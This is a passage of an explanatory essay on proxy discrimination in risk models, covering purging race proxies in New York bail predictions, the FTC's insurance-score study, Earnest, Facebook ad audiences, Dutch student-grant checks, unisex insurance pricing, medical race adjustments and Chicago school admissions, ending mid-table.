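Yang and Dobbie tested purging on court records from New York City. They began with 1,460,462 arraignments, the first court hearings after arrest, from November 2008 to November 2013. They kept the cases of non-Hispanic Black and white men who were charged with a felony or misdemeanour and released before trial. This left 264,379 cases, about three quarters of them with Black defendants. The outcome was whether the defendant missed a court date, because New York judges could lawfully consider only this risk when setting bail. Black defendants missed a court date in 16% of cases, and white defendants did so in 10%.

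The models used eleven inputs, chosen to resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool. They were age, average income in the county of arrest, four tallies of past convictions and missed court dates, and five markers for the current charge. All eleven were significantly correlated with race in at least one of Yang and Dobbie's tests, so deleting the correlated inputs would have left the models with none.

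With so many cases, even slight correlations are statistically significant. Together the inputs explained only 8.5% of the variation in race. The correlations also depended on which other inputs were in the model. Past misdemeanour convictions predicted that a defendant was Black when considered alone, but very slightly predicted that he was white when considered with the other ten inputs.

Among defendants with the same inputs, Black men were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date. Leaving race out changed most of the weights by 0.2 points or less. The largest change was for drink-driving charges, which 12% of white defendants faced but 4% of Black defendants. Such a charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model with race and by 7.2 points in the model without it. The extra 0.8-point reduction arose because defendants with this charge were more likely to be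 white.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk under four models. One included race as an input, one left it out, and one purged its proxy effects. The fourth learned its weights from white defendants only and applied them to everyone.

| | Race used openly | Race left out | Purged | White defendants' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of those released, 50% released | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
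| Black share of those released, 70% released | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Black share of those released, 90% released | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Missed a court date, 50% released | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
| Missed a court date, 70% released | 10.13% | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |
| Missed a court date, 90% released | 12.58% | 12.61% | 12.60% | 12.90% |

The proxy effect worked against Black defendants. Yang and Dobbie estimate that if the city had released half of all defendants, purging would have freed about 1,700 more Black defendants over the five years than leaving race out, and using white defendants' weights would have freed about 1,500 more. When they predicted new arrests instead of missed court dates, the estimates were 1,600 more with purging and 3,800 more with white defendants' weights.

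In the published version, Yang and Dobbie call the reduction in detention substantial. It would matter greatly to the people released, but most of the difference between the models came from no longer using race directly. When half of defendants were released, that step raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and purging the proxy effects added 0.9. At a release rate of 90%, purging made almost no difference. The inputs predicted race weakly and explained only about 4% of the variation in missed court dates, so there was little proxy effect to remove. A tool that used addresses or shopping records might have had a much larger one.

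The fourth model is harder to justify. Yang and Dobbie argue that if biased policing distorts Black defendants' records but not white defendants', it makes sense to use white defendants' data to estimate how much weight a record should get. But the model applies those weights to the distorted records, so it would still overstate the risk of Black men whom the police had arrested more readily.

### Adjusting a single feature

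Instead of purging a whole model, a lender could alter the features that fail a screen. Sharma trains a second model to correct such a feature using a person's other features. Training penalises the second model for making large corrections and for leaving a high share of group members in any range of the corrected feature's values. The lender needs data on race to train the second model, but not to decide on an application.

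One of Sharma's tests used 2018 census survey data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The group recorded as "some other race alone" made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of people without a high school diploma, so education failed a fairly strict version of the screen. Deleting education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One corrected version of education reduced the group's largest share of any education category to 16% and avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss from deletion.

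This correction reduces what one feature reveals about the group, but it does not necessarily remove the proxy effect. As Sharma acknowledges, the lender's model could still infer the group by combining the corrected feature with others. Upstart funded the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Objections to purging

The most practical objection to purging is that it requires race data. An insurer can set a purged price without knowing a customer's race, but it must know the race of the people in its training records. Whether the law allows it to use race even for this is a separate question. Xin and colleagues point to a workaround in which a trusted third party holds the data and runs the calculations without telling the insurer anyone's race.

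Estimated race is a poor substitute for actual race. Suppose the insurer guesses its customers' groups and is right about 80% of each group, whatever car they drive. If it purges its model with these guesses, the surcharge for a red car falls from 25 to about 17. If it is right about 90% of each group, the surcharge is still 10. The guesses capture only part of the difference between the groups, and colour still stands in for the rest. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrections based on an estimated attribute also generally left a gap when the goal was instead to give two groups the same spread of predictions.

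Purging also makes predictions less accurate. In the red car example, it raises the average squared error from 750 back to 900. For New York, Yang and Dobbie estimate that the lost accuracy would lead to 8 more missed court appearances over five years if the city released half of all defendants, though the rates in their table imply closer to 40. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,700 additional Black defendants who would be released.

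They also argue that purging should remove some accuracy, since that accuracy comes from treating people as likely members of a racial group. But where features reveal race well and the groups differ a lot, purging tends to have both a larger benefit, because it changes more people's results, and a larger loss of accuracy. The New York figures therefore can't show that a lender with thousands of features would lose little accuracy by purging.

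Some critics would deny that a model can separate race from everything associated with it. If nearly everyone in group A drove a red car and nearly nobody in group B did, the insurer would have too few exceptions to tell the effect of the car from the effect of the group. Group membership can also stand in for whatever the insurer failed to record. If busy roads explain the whole difference in cost between the groups, purging gives everyone a price of 130 when the insurer doesn't record roads, but changes nothing when it does, leaving group A to pay 160 on average. The result of purging depends on what else is in the data, so it isn't simply the price without race.

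A defender can reply that purging needs no theory of what race is, only the categories in the records, and that it guarantees a model gains nothing from inferring them. This reasonably answers the philosophical objection, but it doesn't help with biased features. Yang and Dobbie accept that purging leaves a racial gap wherever the groups' features differ and can't correct criminal records distorted by policing. They think the only real solution is to find better measures.

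Finally, purging removes favourable proxy effects as well as adverse ones. In Kusner and colleagues' version of the red car, a blind model gives red cars a surcharge of about 40, instead of the 44 found within each group, which slightly helps group A. In the numerical version of the example from the last section, purging raises group A's average price from 156.1 to 156.7, even though both groups cost 150. Using race openly would bring both averages to 150.

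Yang and Dobbie hold that race should not affect a prediction in either direction, so on their view purging proxy effects succeeds even if it leaves a disadvantaged group worse off. Someone who cares more about the group's results could purge only the adverse effects, but would have to explain why the favourable ones should stay.

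## Where have proxies harmed disadvantaged groups?

Few people have measured an adverse proxy effect in a real industry. The US Federal Trade Commission did so in 2007, after Congress told it to investigate whether car insurers' use of credit records was a proxy for race. Later cases involving a student lender, Facebook and the Dutch government show or allege harm to disadvantaged groups but provide much less data.

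### Credit records and car insurance

A credit-based insurance score summarises someone's credit history as a number, based on factors including late payments, debts close to the credit limit and recent applications for credit. Insurers use it to predict how much a customer will claim, not whether they will pay the premium. By 2007 every major American car insurer used such scores. The scores do predict claims, but the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found too little evidence to explain why.

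Five insurers, with 27% of the market, supplied data on policies from 2000 and 2001. Insurers don't record race, so the agency's staff worked it out from Social Security records, a list of Hispanic surnames and census data. Half of the African American customers had scores in the lowest 23% of all scores, and half of the Hispanic customers had scores in the lowest 32%. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised these figures only to 27% and 37%.

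To measure the proxy effect, the staff predicted each customer's claims without the score and then with it. They repeated the second prediction, taking the score's weights from a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. This is a form of purging applied only to the score.

| Group | Change in predicted claims when insurers use scores | Change after purging the score |
|---|---|---|
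| African American | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic white | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asian | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The proxy effect disadvantaged African American and Hispanic customers, but it accounted for only about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. The rest arose because low scores also predicted higher claims among people of the same race.

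The results for different types of cover fit the formula γδ for the proxy effect. African American customers cost insurers 43% more than otherwise similar white customers for collision damage, 48% more for injuries to other people and 63% more for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. For all three, controlling for race, ethnicity and income weakened the link between scores and claims. The cost of customers in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 1.95 to 1.74 times that of customers in the highest tenth for comprehensive cover, and from 2.03 to 1.93 times for collision damage. But for damage to other people's property, African American and Hispanic customers did not cost significantly more than white customers, and the score had no proxy effect.

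The American Insurance Association, a trade body, argued that better location data would probably have removed the remaining proxy effect. This is plausible for comprehensive cover, because the study measured local risk by accident claims, which are a poor guide to where thieves steal cars. It is less convincing for collision damage, because accident claims should measure that risk fairly well.

Other flaws in the data could have hidden part of the proxy effect. Some of the race data were estimates, and controlling for estimated race usually removes only part of a proxy effect. Harbour objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (2007) that the insurers had supplied the data voluntarily, that high-risk drivers were probably under-represented and that the true proxy effect might be larger. Three of her colleagues, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch, replied in *Study of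 Insurance Scores* (2007) that the insurers could not have tailored the data to produce a result about race, because they didn't know their customers' race. The three commissioners added that a separate claims database showed the same relationship between scores and risk. That supports the finding that scores predict claims, but it doesn't show how large the proxy effect is.

The Federal Trade Commission concluded that insurance scores had little effect as a proxy for race, but the Consumer Federation of America (2007) read the same results as showing that scoring was a proxy. The two were partly describing different effects. Scores raised the predicted cost of insuring African Americans by 10%, a large disparity, but removing the proxy effect from the scores would have reduced that increase by only 1.1 percentage points.

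Purging the score also does not remove the proxy effects of other features. The study's measure of local risk raised predicted claims for Hispanic customers by 3.3%, or by 2.2% after purging, so a third of that increase came from the measure's link with race, ethnicity and income. The length of time a customer had been with an insurer raised predicted claims for African Americans by 0.4%, or by 0.1% after purging. These effects are small, but nobody added up the proxy effects of all the features in the model.

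The staff also tried to build a fairer score from 180 items in people's credit records. Their ordinary model used 15 of these. When they added controls for race, ethnicity and income, 13 of the 15 items remained. A model trained only on white customers shared seven items with the original. Both new models predicted claims about as well as the original and gave African American and Hispanic customers almost the same distribution of scores as the original had. A third model, built to avoid items that predicted race, dropped every direct measure of late payment and was much worse at predicting claims.

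### A school's default rate at Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that it had settled a case against Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The dispute was partly about Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. A borrower with a good income and a clean payment record could still lose points because former students of the same college had failed to repay their loans.

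Earnest used this rate in its refinancing model until September 2017. According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points because of the rate, which affected approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement doesn't include approval rates, interest rates or any other measure of the disparity's size.

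If the allegation is correct, Black and Hispanic applicants more often came from colleges with high default rates, so the default rate both correlated with race and influenced the model's output. But it might have influenced the output for reasons other than its correlation with race. Even among applicants of the same race, those from colleges with high default rates might have been more likely to default, perhaps because of what they studied or earned.

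Earnest's staff chose the features and set their weights by hand, based on guesses about what would predict default. Because nobody had estimated the weights from data, the problem didn't come from training, and the usual comparison of weights with and without race is impossible. An investigator could instead compare Earnest's chosen weight for the college's default rate with the weight that repayment records would support, but the settlement reports no such comparison. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the model, so the decisions partly reflected their judgement.

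The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model could reproduce a racial pattern in those decisions even if it didn't use the college's default rate.

Rejected applicants would have struggled to detect the problem themselves. Lenders must give specific reasons for a rejection. Earnest's staff picked these reasons from a menu, and some versions of the menu lacked some of the educational features. According to the allegations, staff sometimes chose another reason when the real one was missing.

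Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate and a ranking of colleges, and to test its models every year for unfair lending. The tests may matter more than the ban, because a model can still use other features that correlate with the two banned ones.

### Facebook's audiences without demographics

Advertisers on Facebook could upload a list of people, such as their customers, and ask for an audience of similar users. After fair housing groups sued the company in 2018, it agreed to build a separate version of this tool for adverts about housing, jobs and credit. The new tool, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religion, politics, school, ZIP code or the profile field that recorded whom users were interested in, but it could still use their behaviour online.

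Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference this made. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with varying shares of men, then ran an advert for Google's search engine to the audiences that Facebook built from them. When the list contained only men, more than 99% of the people who received the advert through the original tool were men. With the new tool, the figure was still more than 95%. A list of only women led to an audience that was 91.2% women. Lists of voters aged 18 to 24 led to audiences with an average age of about 22 with either tool.

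Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers used an indirect method. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then used Facebook's estimates of an advert's reach to work out what share of a larger list of Black voters, and of a larger list of white voters, each audience contained.

| List the advertiser uploaded | Tool | Share of Black voters in the audience | Share of white voters in the audience |
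|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 different lists for each race, the new tool's audiences were slightly less skewed than the original's. But they call the racial results only suggestive, because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists and their race was unknown. Race was also not among the profile fields that Facebook agreed to ignore, so the comparison tests only the removal of clues such as ZIP code.

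These experiments show that the tool used Facebook's remaining data as a proxy for sex and age. They are less informative about ordinary advertising. A list of only women differs from the general population mainly by sex, so an algorithm that looks for similar people is in effect learning to predict sex. An employer's list of staff would differ from the population in many other ways.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test, with an audience built from Facebook employees' email addresses. When they showed a job advert to this audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached, compared with 15% for the phone-number audience. But 47% of the employee-based audience was in California, compared with 2% of the other one, and the tool could still use region and profession.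 Some of the skew towards young men may have come from matching people with similar jobs, which makes the proxy effect hard to isolate.

Facebook's algorithms also affected who saw an advert after the advertiser had chosen an audience. When the researchers used the audience built from random phone numbers, 72% of the people shown an advert for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those shown an advert for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. Changing the audience tool could not fix this, because a different part of the system decided which members of the audience saw each advert.

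### What Meta changed

Facebook's parent company, Meta, reached a new settlement with the US government in June 2022. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022), Meta said it would end Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit adverts. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* gives the civil penalty as $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. Meta also agreed to correct disparities in who saw housing adverts. The Justice Department later announced compliance targets and court oversight until June 2026.

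Meta's replacement, the Variance Reduction System, uses people's stated gender, and estimates of their race based on surnames and ZIP codes, to monitor who sees an advert. It compares each group's share of the advert's showings with the group's share of all adverts recently shown to eligible users. The advert's "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men should receive 50% of the showings but receive 40%, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together. The part that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or gender.

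Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested this by running the same adverts with and without the system. They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender, and switched the system on by declaring an advert to be about housing. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without the system and below 10% in all of them with it. Gender variance was mostly below 5% even without the system.

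The researchers couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they used the average results of the adverts that had the system switched on. Comparing the system's results with their own average makes it look somewhat more accurate than it may be. But in a test with an advert for a hair product associated with Black women, Black users received 60% to 65% of the showings without the system, and 43% to 44% when the researchers switched it on by declaring the advert to be about housing.

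When the researchers declared the same advert to be about jobs or credit, Black users still received 55% to 60%. Meta had extended the system to these categories voluntarily, without binding targets. Under the system, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost advertisers 12% more. In four of the six tests with the hair product, the advert reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, so some of the greater equality came with no gain for the group that had seen it less.

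### Dutch checks on student grants

A government agency can produce a similar disparity with a simple scoring rule. Dutch students can receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and the student finance agency, DUO, checks whether they really do. From 2012 to 2023, it used a score from 0 to 180, based on a rule its staff wrote, to help choose whom to investigate. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents received higher scores. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

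It makes some sense to suspect a student who claims to have moved out but lives very near their parents. But students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents, as the education ministry acknowledged in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted*. They were also more likely to be in vocational education.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, examined the scores of 214,599 students from 2014. They used a program to sort the students into clusters with different rates of high scores, without using data on the students' origins. They then estimated the share of students in each cluster with a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

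| Typical students in the cluster | Share of all students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, far from parents | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, close to parents | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

The clusters give only indirect evidence of how often the agency rated each group as high risk. If students within a cluster were equally likely to get a high score whatever their background, the agency would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and about 18% of other students. The real gap could well be larger, because living near one's parents is probably also correlated with background within a cluster.

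Age alone should have slightly favoured students with a migration background, because the rule gave higher scores to younger students, and older students were more likely to have a non-European background. The other two features, education and distance, more than offset this effect.

The scores also don't explain the whole disparity in checks. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported figures from the national statistics agency showing that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their scores were low. Staff made the final selection, so their choices may have added to the scores' effect, and an audit of the scoring rule alone would have missed this.

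The disparity went unnoticed for over ten years, during which the agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Cursor, a university news site, reported that in June 2026 a Dutch state commission cited the case when it advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling altogether.

### Which cases isolated a proxy effect?

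| Case | Features | What they tracked | Evidence of a proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Credit score | Race and ethnicity | Measured: 1.1 points of a 10% increase for African Americans |
| Earnest | College's default rate | Race | Alleged disparity, with no published figures |
| Special Ad Audiences | Online behaviour | Sex and age, probably race | Proxy use shown, but not its size in ordinary campaigns |
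| Dutch student grants | Education, distance and age | Migration background | Disparity shown, but no estimate of a proxy effect |

Only the insurance study measured the proxy effect, because it had the features, the outcome and at least an estimate of race for the same people. The study of the American health care algorithm and the report on Amazon's CV-screening tool did not isolate a proxy effect.

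In the Dutch case, Holstege and colleagues had only grouped data on students' origins. They knew whether a grant was justified for just 3,179 students, all of whom the agency had investigated. Because the agency used the scores to help choose these students, they may not resemble the rest. The agency would have had to check a random sample of students to find out how much weight distance from parents deserved, and how much of that weight came from its link with migration background. It would also have needed to link each result to the student's background, which privacy law makes difficult.

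Facebook would have needed to predict a better outcome than resemblance to a list, such as whether the people who saw a job advert were qualified and interested. Researchers could then have tested whether online behaviour predicted this outcome equally well among men and women, or predicted it partly by revealing who was a man.

A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Earnest must now keep each applicant's features, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and the repayment history of any loan. An auditor would have most of the data needed to measure a proxy effect, but the required records do not include the applicant's race.

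## When does a proxy effect favour a disadvantaged group?

If the group that prefers red cars costs an insurer less than other people, a model that doesn't use group membership will give red cars a discount. Suppose again that 60% of group A and 20% of group B drive red cars, and that colour has nothing to do with driving. This time, group A's customers cost 100 a year on average and group B's cost 160. Red car owners then cost 115 on average and everyone else costs 140, so the insurer charges those prices. Group A pays 125 on average and group B pays 135. Both would pay 130 if the insurer did not record colour, so the proxy effect favours group A. Its members still pay more than the 100 they cost on average.

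The discount of 25 is again γδ, where γ is the difference in cost between the groups and δ depends on how much more common red cars are in group A. The table gives the prices for each combination of signs.

| Group that costs more | Group with more red cars | Price, red car | Price, other car | Average price, group A | Average price, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 145 | 120 | 135 | 125 |
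| A | B | 115 | 140 | 135 | 125 |
| B | A | 115 | 140 | 125 | 135 |
| B | B | 145 | 120 | 125 | 135 |

Whether red cars get a surcharge or a discount depends on both γ and δ. But as long as δ isn't zero, whether group A's average price rises or falls depends only on the sign of γ. If group A costs less to insure, the insurer either gives a discount for the colour the group's members prefer or adds a surcharge for the colour they avoid. Either way, they pay less on average, and the sign of δ determines which members gain.

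The same holds for any model that adds up weighted features, if γ is the same for everyone. A proxy effect moves a group's average prediction towards the group's average outcome. It favours the group if its members do better than other people with the same features. In the New York court data, Black defendants were more likely to miss a court date than white defendants with the same features, so the proxy effect worked against them.

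A high prediction can harm or help a person, depending on how it is used. An insurer charges more for high predicted costs, but a clinic may offer a test to a patient with a high predicted risk of disease. A proxy that reveals a group's higher rate of illness can therefore help its members.

Two other situations can look like favourable proxy effects. In one, extra information corrects an error in how a model measures a group's members. In the other, an institution chooses a neutral criterion because it expects this to raise a group's share of places.

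### Young women and car insurance

European insurers used to openly charge young men more than young women, because young men made more and larger claims. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats argued that this was sex discrimination. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers would have to stop, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Is car insurance discrimination ruling completely bonkers?* (2011) reported. The ban took effect on 21 December 2012. According to *Risk based pricing* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, the difference between the sexes was mainly among young drivers.

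Women are at a disadvantage in many markets but not in this one. The case is still useful because insurers lost information that had favoured one group, and other features could partly replace it.

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated how much proxies for sex would affect premiums once insurers were banned from using sex itself. They analysed about 36,000 liability policies that a German insurer had priced in 2011, when it still used sex openly. They then calculated prices with sex left out, and again with its proxy effects removed as well. Before the ban, women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than men with the same recorded features, including the type of car and the distance they drove. Women aged 41 to 45 paid €8 more than comparable men, and women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more.

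When Aseervatham and colleagues left sex out of their pricing model, the largest proxy effect was for young women. Removing this effect would have brought young men's and women's prices closer together, so it preserved part of the young women's discount. Engine power was a likely proxy for sex, since among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59.

Middle-aged men also drove more powerful cars than women of their age, but the proxy effect was negligible for this group because sex made little difference to the price. Among older drivers, women paid more than comparable men, so a proxy for sex should work against women. The same feature can therefore favour women at 22, make little difference at 43 and count against them at 73.

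Even the young women's proxy effect probably replaced only a small part of their discount. In simulated data, a correlation of 0.6 between a dropped variable and a remaining feature restored about 30% of the original gap. The strongest correlation between sex and a feature in the insurer's records was only about 0.3. The researchers note that insurers could strengthen the effect by letting a feature's weight vary with age. They calculated these prices, though, on the assumption that the insurer's 2011 prices reflected real differences in claims.

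### Did proxies bring the gap back?

The British government had forecast that young women's premiums could rise by up to 25% and young men's could fall by 10%. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported a rise of 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19 within weeks of the ban. But a later study by the comparison site GoCompare (summarised in Newcastle University, 2016) found a rise of only £9 for women aged 17 to 20 between November 2012 and November 2013. Premiums were falling across the market at the time, so the ban's effect is hard to isolate.

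The gap between all men and all women first shrank and then grew. It was £121 in December 2011, according to Zego's *Gender & Car Insurance Statistics in the UK*. Ledger Insights cites figures from the comparison site Confused.com that put the gap at £27 just after the ban, £51 two years later and £101 two years after that. In September 2026, men's quotes averaged £764 and women's £628, a gap of £136, according to Confused.com's *Has car insurance gone up?*

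Inflation exaggerates this recovery. Men were paying 26% more than women on average shortly before the ban (£536 against £425, according to Insurance Times' *“Carmageddon” yet to emerge ahead of EU Gender Directive*) and 22% more in 2026. The sources also use different sets of quotes.

Confused.com attributes the remaining gap to differences in driving and claims history, mileage, occupation and type of car. Some of these differences would produce a gap even without a proxy effect. For example, if people with powerful cars make larger claims whatever their sex, and men own more of those cars, men will pay more on average even under purged prices.

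Occupation is the most disputed feature. The ratings agency Fitch argued that it reveals a person's driving habits and is not a proxy for sex, according to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. Fitch cited a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, who are mostly men, received lower quotes than nurses, who are mostly women. The highest quotes went to owners of mobile discos, who often drive home late at night. But insurers still used sex directly in 2011, so the survey can't show how occupation affected quotes once using sex was banned. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared quotes from before and after the ban. He reported in 2015 that young drivers in mostly male occupations had come to pay more relative to those in mostly female ones, as we would expect if occupation were acting as a proxy for sex.

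HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies Post Implementation Review* (2019) concluded that the ban's success could not be judged from the prices men and women pay, because insurers had also found new ways to measure risk, such as telematics, in which a device in the car records how someone drives. One British company launched after the ban under the name "Drive Like a Girl", but it insured both sexes and required such a device.

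If such devices measure the driving habits that make young women cheaper to insure, γ shrinks towards zero and proxies for sex lose their value. Young women would still pay less on average, but a careful young man would also get a low price and a reckless young woman would not.

### When more information helps a group

A person from a group with poor average outcomes can lose out because a lender knows too little about them. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) describes a lender that predicts each applicant's ability to repay from financial data, without knowing their group. With little data, the lender's best prediction stays close to the average for people with similar finances. Capable applicants from the poorer group are then likely to get lower scores than equally capable applicants from the richer group.

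Suppose ability follows a bell curve in each group, with an average of μ. Let r be the share of the variation in ability that the lender's data capture. The expected score of someone with true ability a is

(1 − r)μ + ra

The score equals the person's ability if r is 1, and the group's average for everyone in the group if r is 0. The table uses values from Reich's illustration and follows three applicants who all have an ability of 1.

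| Applicant's group | Group average, μ | Share captured, r | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Lower average | −1 | 50% | 0 |
| Lower average, with more data | −1 | 80% | 0.6 |

Reich calls collecting extra data about the group with the lower average "affirmative information". She tested it on US census survey data, using education in place of race. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school reported paying their rent, mortgage and utilities, compared with 89% of those who had not. At every cut-off she tried, a model that used only income, assets and debt was less likely to approve less-educated people who paid than more-educated people who paid. She then gave the model much more information about less-educated people, including whether they had enough food and took part in social programmes.

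At many cut-offs, the extra data led the model to approve a larger share of reliable less-educated payers. At first, setting a lower cut-off for this group raised that share further. But a lender required to do this may tighten its standards for everyone. When Reich simulated that response, the extra data helped reliable less-educated payers more than the lower cut-off did, except when defaults cost the lender very little. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) makes a similar point using a model of college admissions. Separate thresholds let a college admit more students from a group but don't help it identify the most skilled ones.

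The extra data can also hurt applicants from the lower group. One with an ability of −3 would have an expected score of −2 with the sparse data and −2.6 with the richer data. A lender that approves nearly everyone uses new information mainly to find people to reject. Collecting the data also costs money.

The gain in Reich's theoretical model comes from learning more about individuals, not from a proxy effect. The model assumes that people with the same financial data have the same expected ability in both groups, so γ is zero and the lender gains nothing by guessing an applicant's group.

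### Race in medical predictions

Medical researchers have found that adding race to a model can direct more care to patients from minority groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

A family history of the disease is a standard warning sign, but it was probably recorded less completely for Black participants. Only 5.9% of them reported a known family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often. A recorded family history multiplied the odds of cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer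 History*, which covered 522,105 primary care patients, likewise found that the completeness of family history records varied with race, sex and language.

Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one that included race and let the weight on family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race raised the proportion of Black participants in the higher-risk half of the predictions from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall accuracy barely changed, with an AUC of 0.613 against 0.606.

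Incomplete records may not account for the whole increase. Among participants with no recorded family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. The researchers attribute this partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment, which a model that includes race also captures.

Diabetes screening is a similar case. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used national survey data on 18,000 adults to predict who had the disease. They assumed screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, too low for a test, although the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Because the model left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect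 to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

Both studies concern race itself, not a proxy, but they show where a proxy could help. If the diabetes model also included the language a patient spoke at home, it could detect part of the extra risk among Asian patients, and more of them would get a test. Asian patients who spoke English at home would not benefit, and their scores might fall.

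Adding race can also do harm. A formula for kidney function raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts that this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. The formula relied on a biological assumption that critics consider poorly supported, whereas the bowel cancer study could check its predictions against recorded diagnoses.

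### Removing criminal records from job applications

Many American states and cities bar employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. One aim is to help Black applicants, who are more likely to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr studied these bans in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect, and used names to suggest each applicant's race. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more afterwards.

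The likely explanation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' criminal records used race as a proxy for them. Black applicants without a record could no longer show that they had none. Similarly, Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found in *Deleting a Signal* that state bans on credit checks in hiring reduced Black jobseekers' chances of finding work.

These experiments and laws involved human recruiters who could infer race from a name. A model that received names or addresses could make the same substitution, but the studies did not test one. Research on how the criminal-record bans affected actual employment has also produced conflicting results.

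### Neighbourhoods in place of race in Chicago

An institution that is barred from using race can look for a neutral criterion that favours the same people a racial preference would. It can choose the criterion's weight without training a model, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the criterion is more common in the group it wants to help.

Chicago's selective public high schools used racial quotas until 2009 and since 2010 have considered applicants' neighbourhoods instead. The city ranks census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, by features such as income, home ownership, adult education and the share of single-parent households, and sorts them into four tiers. Each school fills 30% of its places by score alone and reserves 17.5% for each tier. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines grades with two sets of test results.

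*The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (Ellison and Pathak, 2021) compares the tiers with the old quotas at the two most selective schools, Walter Payton and Northside, using applications from 2013–14.

| | Payton, quotas | Payton, tiers | Northside, quotas | Northside, tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 28% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
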